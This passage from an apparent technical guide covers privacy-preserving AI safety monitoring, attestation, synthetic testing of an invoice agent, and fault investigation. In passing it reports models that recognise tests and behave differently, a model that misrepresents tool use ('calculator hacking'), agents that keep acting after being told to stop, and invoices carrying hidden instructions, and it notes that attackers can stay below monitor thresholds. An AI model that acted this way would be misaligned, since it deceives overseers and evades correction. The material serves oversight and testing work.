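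OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) noted that some recent models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explicitly compared OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's. Gogia said at the time that the two differed over evidence, with Anthropic wanting enough content to investigate a case and OpenAI wanting to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer.

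Anthropic largely removed that difference on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until the system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, so for those customers it did not have the stored records it had called necessary in June. The public beta opened on 23 November. Anthropic still requires 30 days of retention for the most capable models, as Metz reports, but customers can now keep the records in their own cloud accounts.

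### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's existing checks assess each request separately. Private Safety Processing adds software that looks for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI offers it in two forms.

In the first, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing, prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer sets up and controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine them for signs of misuse. If they find any, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff don't receive the content, even when the software flags it.

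The customer investigates with its own records. If it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can appeal and choose which evidence to share. A customer that shares nothing may find it hard to prove that an alert was wrong, since OpenAI's staff have only its category and severity.

In the second form, OpenAI stores the content itself. According to the August preview, the customer controls the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy. OpenAI's API documentation calls this option Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off". It says that OpenAI may, after written notice, replace zero data retention with Private Retention for particular models and customers. The documentation mentions encrypted logs but doesn't repeat that the customer controls the keys. It excludes the content from human review "unless required by applicable law". Customers may want to ask how OpenAI would carry out such a review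 if it doesn't have the keys.

Private Retention covers only three of OpenAI's API endpoints, where OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. Keeping a sample is less intrusive than keeping a full copy but less useful for detection. If OpenAI kept a random tenth of unflagged requests, it would on average hold only one or two of the twelve requests in the earlier example.

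Both forms keep the exception for suspected images of child sexual abuse, because US law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases. OpenAI notes that other providers of frontier models have the same duty.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

An organisation applies to Anthropic, which checks whether it is eligible. The customer then provides storage in its own cloud account and sets up the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, reports that the system writes encrypted safety records to that storage. These may include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copies after the transfer.

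Software then searches the stored records for stolen credentials and for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons. Metz describes occasional 15-minute scans in which the cloud service runs Anthropic's software. Help Net Security reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's own managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays within its environment.

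When the software finds a possible problem, it creates a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, the case contains the category of harm, the case's status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the case from storage or through an API and add it to the system they use for other security alerts. Anthropic also receives an alert and some metadata, but it can't open the related content.

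The press accounts differ on what happens next. Abdullahi writes that the security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Exame reports that the customer's staff can't read the encrypted safety records directly. Both can be true if the team looks up the transcript numbers in its own separate logs. A customer without such logs might receive an alert it can't investigate, so it should find out whether it needs them before signing up.

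The customer should also check which protections it has switched on. Anthropic's September announcement described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. On Anthropic's own platform, the beta covers requests through the Messages API, the company's main interface for calling a model, but doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents. As with OpenAI's settings, adding one of those features can change where content goes.

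| | OpenAI: zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI: Private Retention | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content lies | Storage that the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure | The customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer controls the storage; OpenAI doesn't describe the keys separately | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer |
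| What reads the content | OpenAI's software | OpenAI's software | Anthropic's software, which Amazon or Google runs in some deployments |
| What the provider's staff receive | Category and severity of an alert | Category and severity of an alert | An alert and monitoring metadata |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| How to dispute an alert | Share evidence with OpenAI | Share evidence with OpenAI | Report back to Anthropic; the announcement sets out no separate appeal |
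| Main limits | OpenAI keeps suspected child abuse images; some endpoints aren't eligible | The same image rule; human review if the law requires it; three endpoints | Doesn't automatically cover files, batches or hosted agents |
| Availability | Eligible customers; rollout began in September 2026 | OpenAI notifies particular customers | Eligible customers; public beta since 23 November 2026 |

### When the customer is an agent developer

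Both systems give the provider's customer control of the content. For the invoice agent, that customer is the firm, not its clients. If the firm switched on either system without further arrangements, it could end up holding the documents that its closed clients don't allow it to see.

Each closed client could open its own account with the model provider and connect its own storage. The firm would then have to maintain up to 20 separate set-ups, and a small client might not be eligible. Alternatively, the clients could agree in writing to let the firm store records in a form that nobody at the firm can read. Anthropic says it is working to support third-party products that serve eligible customers, which might eventually make this easier.

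The firm would also need to decide who handles alerts. If an alert concerned a closed client, the firm could pass the transcript number to the one person there who is allowed to read traces. That person could find the right trace only if the agent had recorded the provider's transcript number beside its own run number. Adding that field even before the firm adopts either system would be sensible, because engineers can't add it to old records.

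### What the customer still has to trust

A provider's software can still have access to content that its staff can't see. The software has to decrypt a conversation before searching it, even if the customer owns the key. Anthropic's guide *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* describes a related product, in which customers manage the encryption keys for data that Anthropic itself stores. The customer creates a key and gives an Anthropic account permission to encrypt and decrypt with it, which the customer can later withdraw. The customer's audit log records each time Anthropic uses the key, but not what the software does with the decrypted text.

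Both companies reply that no employee reads the content under these arrangements and that they don't train on it unless the customer agrees. These limits are valuable, particularly against a curious or dishonest employee, but a customer can't confirm from outside that the companies follow them. Gogia considers the design entirely feasible and sees verification as the hard part.

Like the labels in the firm's access table, alerts can reveal information about a customer even if they contain no text. The provider could infer what kind of research a small pharmaceutical company was doing from a series of biological-risk alerts, even if every alert was a false alarm.

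The customer also has to investigate alerts and provide the staff to do it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic says customers asked for this because their own teams already have the training and clearance to read sensitive material. That is convincing for a large bank, but the invoice firm's two reviewers know about payments and might not recognise an attempt to break into a database.

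Storage should cost much less than staff time. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system itself, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and transferring data. Anthropic told Metz that it expects these fees to be "immaterial". That seems right for the invoice firm, whose closed clients run about 34,000 tasks in 30 days. If each task left a one-megabyte record, storage at a typical price of two cents per gigabyte a month would cost less than a dollar, excluding the other charges. If one alert a day took an hour to investigate, staff would spend 30 hours on alerts over the same period.

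Misuse is harder to deal with when the customer is responsible for it. An employer has good reason to investigate an employee who misuses the model, but if the employer is behind the misuse, it both receives the warning and controls the evidence. OpenAI can act on the signal alone, and Anthropic receives its own alert, but neither can read the conversation to confirm whether misuse occurred. Anthropic's reviewers could have read it under the June policy.

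Separate storage may also make it harder to connect an attack spread over several customers. If someone sent the twelve requests from the earlier example through stolen accounts at three companies, each company's storage would contain four, with a combined ratio of only 16 to 1. The provider could compare alerts across customers, but four requests might never trigger one. Both providers want to detect activity across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement how the software would link conversations stored by different customers.

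These options aren't open to everyone. Anthropic's access request page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that applying doesn't guarantee access. The companies that helped design Anthropic's system included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank regulators class as globally systemically important. Metz reports that start-ups also took part, and OpenAI says that customers of different sizes are shaping the design of its system. But a business without a cloud account or a security team would struggle to use either company's system. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Private Safety Processing also doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention.

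Neither company's announcement gives the share of misuse that its software catches or the share of honest accounts that it flags. If ten of a million accounts were misusing the service, a monitor that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged one honest account in 1,000 would produce 8 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If it wrongly flagged only one honest account in 100,000, it would produce about 10 false alerts. A customer needs to know the rate of false alerts to decide how many reviewers to hire.

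Providers have a reason to withhold some details, because attackers could use them to stay below the threshold. Providers could still publish overall error rates from tests with planted attacks. They would have to repeat those tests for new models, since detection depends on the model as well as the monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor when it states in its written reasoning that it intends to cheat than when it leaves this out.

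Even a very accurate system of this kind would probably have missed the Harlow payment, because paying the wrong one of two similar suppliers isn't an attack. Anthropic's software looks for serious misuse and for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a vulnerability to enter an internal database. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. These monitors might catch the agent if hidden text in an invoice led it to attack a client's accounting system. But neither company claims to detect ordinary failures, and Gogia notes that OpenAI doesn't present its system as a forensic record for businesses either, so the invoice firm would still need its own checks.

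### Enclaves and remote attestation

Technical proof could replace some of the trust that these systems require. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer where the hardware encrypts and isolates a program's memory so that the machine's owner can't look inside. Running programs this way is called confidential computing. Google says that administrators have no access to the programs on the protected machines of Private AI Compute, its service that runs AI models for phones.

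Isolation alone doesn't tell an outsider which program is inside. Remote attestation does, in four steps:

1. As the program loads, the hardware computes a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs.
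4. If they match, the device sends its data in encrypted form, using a key that only the enclave can use.

WhatsApp uses this method for AI features such as message summaries. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how a separate company first relays the request to hide the user's internet address. The phone then checks the fingerprint of the enclave's software against a ledger kept by another outside company, so Meta can't quietly substitute a different program. NCC Group's security assessment of the summaries (2025) identifies that company as Cloudflare, which also logs fingerprints of the instructions given to the language model.

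Those instructions would matter just as much for a safety monitor, because the same language model could look for cyberattacks under one set of instructions and for trade secrets under another. If a provider ran its monitor in an enclave and logged both the code and the instructions, customers could confirm that the approved version had read their conversations. An auditor who had inspected that version could also tell them that it sent out only a category and a severity. Without such an inspection, customers would know that the program was the same one that ran yesterday, but not what it did. Attestation also wouldn't show how many attacks the monitor missed.

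Enclaves have weaknesses of their own. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta's system didn't tie an attestation to a particular connection, so an attacker could have replayed a genuine attestation to make a different connection look trustworthy. Meta fixed this. Before launch, it resolved 16 of the 28 issues the audit found and partly addressed four. It explained why it left the other eight open, all of them low-severity or informational.

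NCC Group (2025) also reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, with ten consultants working a total of 100 person-days, but excluded the phone apps that connect to the service and the underlying confidential computing platform, which uses AMD chips. Anyone relying on the result still has to trust AMD's hardware. Researchers have extracted secrets from several types of enclave by measuring small differences in timing or by attaching equipment to a computer's memory, so an operator with physical access remains a threat.

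A monitor that nobody can see inside is also harder to run. Each update changes the enclave's measurement, so someone has to approve and publish the new version before customers' systems will accept it. A slow approval process would delay new detection rules, which matters because attackers adapt quickly. Publishing those rules in full would help attackers avoid them. If a customer disputes an alert, the provider's engineers can't open the enclave to see what went wrong. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such designs.

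OpenAI's preview of Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards describe storage, keys and limits on staff access, but neither mentions enclaves or attestation. OpenAI's API documentation refers customers to a technical whitepaper for more detail. A customer who wants proof can ask both companies whether the monitoring software runs in an enclave, who publishes the enclave's measurement, and whether an outside auditor has inspected the code.

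OpenAI uses confidential computing in a separate product, Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models process them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI first presented it on 29 September and announced tests with a small group of business customers on 25 November. iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) describes it and Private Safety Processing as two parts of one package and reports no date for a wider launch. If the two products are combined and OpenAI can't see a request while the model is answering it, any safety software that reads the request would also have to run inside the protected environment.

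## Testing the live agent and its monitors with artificial tasks

To check its agent and monitors, the invoice firm needs runs whose correct outcome it knows. At closed clients, only the clients' own staff can determine that outcome from the documents. With an artificial task, the firm knows the correct outcome in advance and may read the whole trace, because it contains no client data.

The result of an artificial task applies to customers only if they use the same agent that was tested. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff and internal tests missed three faults in Claude Code. Employees were using different builds from customers, one fault appeared only in stale sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic plans to have more employees use the exact public builds. After infrastructure bugs in 2025, it had already decided to run quality tests continuously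 on its production systems (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

### Setting up a fictional client

The firm can add a fictional 51st client with its own ledger, suppliers and clerk, using the same servers, agent version and tools as its 50 real clients. The firm should run the artificial tasks in both its ordinary and its zero-retention projects at the model provider, because a fault may affect only one project. It should spread the tasks over the day, in case a fault appears only at busy hours. If the firm keeps a list of the artificial run numbers where the agent can't read it, it can leave these runs out of its failure counts and invoices.

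The tasks must not move real money. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank handles a similar problem when it tests new versions of its customer-service agents on simulated customers before release. Tools that would change something return invented answers, while tools that only look things up may stay connected. These tests exposed failed tool calls and a server set-up that couldn't process tool calls at all, but they couldn't reveal delays, side effects or errors in the systems behind the replaced tools.

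The invoice firm can test more of the real system by letting the agent book payments in the real accounting software and blocking only the transfer to the bank. A weekly payment of €1 between two of the firm's own accounts would test the transfer. If some tasks imitate attacks, such as an invoice with hidden instructions, the firm should warn the model provider first, since the provider's safety software may raise an alert.

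Most tasks should resemble everyday invoices. The firm should also add one for every kind of failure it has already confirmed, such as confusing the two Harlow companies, and some that the agent should refuse. A program should then compare the ledger, not the agent's closing message, with the acceptable results for each task. Mirto and colleagues point out that agents can take different paths from the same starting point, so testers have to define acceptable variation instead of expecting identical results. In the Harlow task, for example, asking the clerk which supplier she means is as good as choosing the correct one.

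### How many tasks it takes to notice a fault

Suppose an update causes 0.8% of requests to fail at random, and the firm runs 100 artificial tasks a day. The chance that at least one task meets the fault is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

But if the agent already fails 2% of these tasks, the firm won't recognise the extra failure. It expects 2 failures on a normal day and about 2.8 with the fault, and chance typically moves the daily count by 1.4.

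A week of results helps, but not enough. The firm would expect 14 failures in 700 tasks normally and between 19 and 20 with the fault. If it raised an alarm at 21, it would have a false alarm in just under 5% of normal weeks and notice the fault in only about 40% of affected ones. To notice it within a week 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the firm needs about

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

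tasks, where p₀ is the normal failure rate, 2%, and p₁ is the rate with the fault, 2.78%. The result is about 2,200 tasks a week, or 320 a day. With the stricter three-sigma limit from the firm's control charts, it would need about 5,100 a week. The Harlow run cost about two cents, so 320 daily runs would cost less than €7. Writing good tasks and checking their answers will cost far more.

Easier tasks can reveal the same fault with fewer runs. If the agent normally fails 0.1% of a set of simple invoices, 700 runs a week are enough. Three or more failures would occur in about 3% of normal weeks and 95% of weeks with the fault. But simple invoices won't show that the agent is getting worse at difficult ones, so the firm should run both kinds and chart them separately.

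Repeating a failed task helps show whether it failed by chance or because something changed. If a task normally fails 2% of the time, three or more failures in five repeats will occur by chance only about once in 13,000 sets of five. Repeated failure therefore suggests that something about this task now causes the agent to fail. If all five repeats succeed, the first failure may have been chance or a fault that occurs at random, and only the weekly total can distinguish them. Neither repeats nor totals will detect a fault that affects only credit notes if the firm's test tasks include none.

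The firm can check cheaply for changes made by the model provider. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities, which show how likely the model considers each possible next token. A shift suggests that the model or the system running it has changed. The researchers checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they found roughly one or two likely changes per endpoint per year. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

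A later method needs only the model's answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, searched for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change in the model can affect which one it produces. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it was redirecting requests to a different model. The researchers counted a change only if the new behaviour lasted at least four days, to rule out brief disturbances. If the invoice firm waited that long, a fault in 0.8% of its 20,000 weekly tasks would cause about 90 more failures.

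The firm can use these probes to decide when to run extra tasks. Using them also avoids the cost of running large tests constantly. According to Chauvin and colleagues, that cost ended a project called DailyBench after 40 days. However, the probes can't show whether a change made the agent worse, and they miss faults in the firm's own tools.

Artificial tasks also become less useful over time. A change in a tax rate can make an expected answer wrong, clients can stop sending a type of document, or an engineer can adjust the agent's instructions until it passes one particular test. The firm could replace ten of its 100 tasks each month, running the old and new ones side by side for two weeks first. Without that overlap, a harder batch of tasks would make the agent look as if it had gotten worse.

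### Making tasks resemble work that nobody may read

The agent may fail less often on invented invoices because they are tidier than real ones. At Nubank, simulated customers wrote far more than real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in only 22% of simulated conversations, compared with 89% of real ones.

The simulation was better at comparing versions of the agent than at predicting failure rates. Alcobaça and colleagues compared simulated and real conversations for four versions, and the simulation correctly identified the best and the worst. But it gave the worst version a failure score of 0.556, compared with 0.437 in real conversations. The correlation across versions was 0.74, which they call high. With only four versions, though, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Two of the researchers work at Guardrails AI, which makes the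 simulator.

Group-level summaries can make the invoice firm's tasks more realistic. If a system like Clio reports a group of "payments booked after an ambiguous supplier search", the firm can write invoices from suppliers with similar names. The share of photographs in the tasks meant to represent closed clients should also match the metadata. But a summary won't include the faint print or unusual layout that made an invoice hard for the agent to read.

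Material from people who consented to share it keeps such details. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat and had recent OpenAI models write new final replies. On average, the rates of bad behaviour in these replies were within about a factor of three of the real rates, although the conversations were two to three years old. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains few long tasks that use tools. The invoice firm would do better to adapt runs from its open clients, if their instructions allow it.

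The most realistic tasks are the closed clients' own old invoices. A client can copy its ledger, have the agent process last year's invoices again, and compare the results with bookings that suppliers' statements have since confirmed. It then sends the firm only the number of successes and failures for each document type. The sample should include bookings that clerks had to correct, because those are the hardest cases. These tests still send invoices to the model provider, so they should run in the zero-retention project.

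### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI has tested a version of this approach on a large scale. Its researchers described evaluations built from production traffic in a December 2025 blog post, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report a fuller study of four GPT-5 series models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a model about to be released write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers applied the same checks to real traffic and compared the rates.

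The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats and traffic from employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. Software removed account identifiers and other identifying details before the tests, and they published only aggregate results. The study shows what a company can learn from users who permit this use of their data, but its forecasts don't cover customers like the invoice firm's closed clients.

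The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. A true rate of 10 in 100,000 might therefore be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The researchers also compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

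The simulation did less well against a simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. Where behaviour had changed substantially, it had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. Williams and colleagues add that they revised them after the release, before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes, and corrected two errors after seeing them. They therefore don't treat the method's final advantage over the difficult prompts as confirmed.

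The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real systems rather than from changes in what users asked. If the systems had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is strong evidence for running artificial tasks on the live servers and tools.

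Agents are harder to simulate because a replayed action could change real files or send real messages. In a test on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI's own employees, the researchers therefore had a language model invent the tools' replies. A second model then tried to tell the simulated runs from the real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one in 49.5% of comparisons when the first model also had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only versions of network services, and in 11.6% without this help. Random guessing would give 50%. Both models were GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might still spot differences.

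Tests with artificial tasks still can't measure rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The invoice firm would need ten weeks to process 200,000 real tasks.

### Whether the model recognises a test

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Training can make models more likely to recognise tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn reports that some alignment training at least doubled the test awareness he and his colleagues measured in OpenAI's o3 model.

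Models are much less likely to recognise a test built from realistic material. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. In conventional alignment tests, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in between 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real traffic. A model could also recognise a test without writing that down, and these figures wouldn't show it.

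The simulated conversations began with real users' words, so the invoice firm can't expect its invented invoices to be as convincing. Round amounts, a supplier called "Example Ltd" or a batch that arrives every night at three could each show that they are artificial. The firm can mix artificial invoices with real ones from open clients and have a separate model or people try to tell them apart. Seven specialists at Nubank identified 35 of 50 simulated conversations and mistook 8 of 50 real ones for simulations.

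Recognising a test probably matters less for ordinary errors than for misbehaviour. An agent that confuses two suppliers isn't choosing to fail, although it might search more carefully if it suspected a test. OpenAI's study measured misbehaviour rather than mistakes of this kind. The firm can use metadata to check whether the agent takes more steps or asks more questions on artificial invoices than on similar real ones. If it does, its success rate on the artificial invoices probably overstates how well it handles real ones.

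### Planting failures to test the monitors

The firm can also use artificial tasks to measure how many failures its monitors miss. It makes the agent fail on the fictional client's account and counts how often a monitor flags the failure. For example, it can alter the supplier search so that it returns only the wrong Harlow company. Rabanser and colleagues similarly inject time-outs and error messages to measure how well agents handle broken tools. Altering the tool's reply is more realistic than editing a finished record, because the agent still writes its usual confident closing message. The firm should check the ledger afterwards and count only the runs that failed, since the agent may notice the problem and ask the clerk.

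Suppose the firm plants 200 failures and its monitors catch 150. Their sensitivity is 75%, with a 95% interval of

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200)

or about 69% to 81%. This uncertainty has only a modest effect on the corrected failure rate, which depends far more on specificity.

The delay before a flag matters as well, because a clerk can stop a payment only for a short time. Some monitors check a booking immediately, while others wait for a supplier's statement, which the firm also has to invent for its fictional suppliers. The results might look like this:

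| Planted failure | Number planted | Caught within a day | Caught within a week | Caught within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice paid twice | 50 | 47 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong amount | 50 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong currency | 50 | 5 | 35 | 42 |
| Supplier with a similar name | 50 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| All | 200 | 90 | 130 | 150 |

The firm should include the missed failures when it reports how long it took to catch failures. The median delay for the 150 failures it caught is less than a day, but half of all 200 failures took longer than a day to catch or were never caught. The firm should also record when a person first read each flag, since a flag that sits unread over a weekend doesn't stop a payment.

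The overall catch rate of 75% depends on the mix of failures the firm planted. If half of all real failures involved similar supplier names and the other three types were equally common, the monitors would catch only 60%. The firm rarely knows the real mix at closed clients, so it should publish the catch rate for each type.

Even these figures probably overstate how well the monitors work. People plant failures they can imagine, and the people who built the monitors probably imagined the same ones. The fictional client's supplier list may lack the duplicates and old addresses that make real errors hard to spot. Planted errors also tend to be large. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 study by planting changes of graded size in five open models, including deleting a fraction of the numbers that make up each model. Their method reliably detected the deletion of 0.1% of the numbers,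 while the set of algebra questions detected deletions reliably only at about 6%. A test with only large deletions would have made the two methods look equally good. The invoice firm can likewise plant amounts that are wrong by €1,000, €100 and €1.

OpenAI's study shows how much can depend on an untested monitor. Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. They had planned to conclude from such a result that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations, but this assumes that the audit never misses a kind that appears at least ten times. Their main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking before release, which they describe as limited support from a single, fairly common behaviour.

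The firm can make its own test harder by asking someone who didn't build the monitors to choose which failures to plant, and by recreating errors that clerks or suppliers found after every monitor had missed them. It should also mix in correct runs, so that a monitor can't score well by flagging everything on the fictional client's account. The firm still won't know how sensitive the monitors are to kinds of failure that nobody has thought to plant.

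## From a report to a confirmed fault and a repair

If nobody thought to plant a kind of failure, the firm usually learns of it from a clerk's or supplier's complaint. The clerk may have misread the ledger, the agent may have made a single random error, or an update may be misdirecting payments at every client. At a closed client, the firm has to find out which of these happened without opening the trace.

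Reliability engineers handle complaints through a cycle called failure reporting, analysis and corrective action, or FRACAS. They record each failure in a standard form, look for its cause, make a change, and check whether that kind of failure has become rarer. Pan, Hong and Xie apply the cycle to AI agents, where a repair may be a retrained model, a revised rule or a narrower permission. They also warn that evidence about an agent may no longer hold once its model, instructions or tools change. Each repair therefore needs testing like any other update.

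### Working without the trace

The firm should start with the steps that expose no content and stop once it knows enough to repair the fault.

A team can begin by grouping reports by agent version, tool and time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this after users complained that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. A new feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that served the conversation, and they were soon sorting more than 100 issues a day. They also trained models to relate hourly user retention to metadata such as software version, time of day and server cluster. The results gave some support to tests that had shown slight problems on older hardware, and OpenAI removed that hardware.

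Grouping can also produce false leads. Suppose 10 of 12 reports concern a version that runs half of all tasks. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided only about 2% of the time. But if the firm checks 20 unrelated groupings, it has about a one in three chance of finding at least one such split by chance. A pattern in the reports is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof.

The firm must then decide which fault to work on first. Pan, Hong and Xie estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They add that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so a count of reports is a poor guide. One €400,000 payment to the wrong account matters more than 200 late messages. Payments that a bank can still stop should come first.

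Next, the firm tries to reproduce the failure on its fictional client's account. This is difficult because, as Huo and colleagues explain, engineers who have seen a single failure may not know whether it came from a defect, chance or a passing condition in the environment. A few successful attempts don't show that the agent is free of the fault. If a fault appears in 20% of attempts, the firm needs 11 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once, and if it appears in 5%, the firm needs 45.

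If invented invoices don't reproduce the fault, the client can run a diagnostic program on its own records. The program might apply the supplier-name check to past payments and report only "names differ: 3 of 41". The client's staff should be able to inspect the program and its output before anything leaves their systems.

The firm can also ask for a single trace. It should say which run it needs and why, who will read the trace, and when the firm will delete it. The request has to go to someone authorized to release the supplier's data as well as the clerk's. A safer option is to ask the user to recreate the problem with harmless material. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, an apparent support reply asks a user to reproduce the fault in a new Codex chat and submit that session.

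Some contracts allow emergency access, which lets the developer's staff open a trace without asking first. Both sides should agree on the rules before the agent goes live, because a developer facing an angry client will find reasons to look. Sensible rules would limit access to serious, ongoing harm that nobody can stop any other way. One employee would request access, another would approve it, and it would expire after a few hours. The client would receive a log that the developer can't alter, and both sides would review each use afterwards. The invoice firm's contracts with closed clients have no such clause, so even in an emergency it has to reach the one person at the client who may read traces. It therefore needs phone numbers for that person and a deputy.

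The firm may have to act before it knows the cause. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an update is causing €3,000 of harm a day, and engineers need five more days to be sure. Waiting would cost an expected €6,000. If restoring the previous version costs €2,000, the firm should do it now. It should keep the suspect version running for its fictional client so engineers can still study the fault. Developers of high-risk systems may have to inform the authorities before they change anything.

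Once the engineers have a repair, they should add the failure to the firm's artificial tasks as a regression test and run it on every later version in case the fault comes back. Huo and colleagues observe that developers rarely do this with problems they find in traces. Because an agent's answers vary, they suggest checking relationships between results as well as exact results. A good test for the Harlow fault is whether the agent pays the same supplier when the search lists the two companies in the opposite order.

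Finally, the firm should tell the people who reported the problem what it found, even if it found nothing, because clerks who never hear back have little reason to report the next error.

### Three faults in Claude in 2025

In early August 2025, users began reporting that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's postmortem, its staff couldn't at first tell these reports apart from the usual variation in feedback. They opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults.

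| Fault | Introduced | Requests affected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for a new version with a much longer input limit | 5 August | At first 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Fix deployed on 4 September; complete on Amazon Bedrock by 18 September |
| A wrong setting made servers occasionally produce out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
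| New code triggered a hidden compiler bug, so that the model sometimes lost its most probable next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

A small share of requests can affect many users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The system tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others saw none, which made the reports look contradictory.

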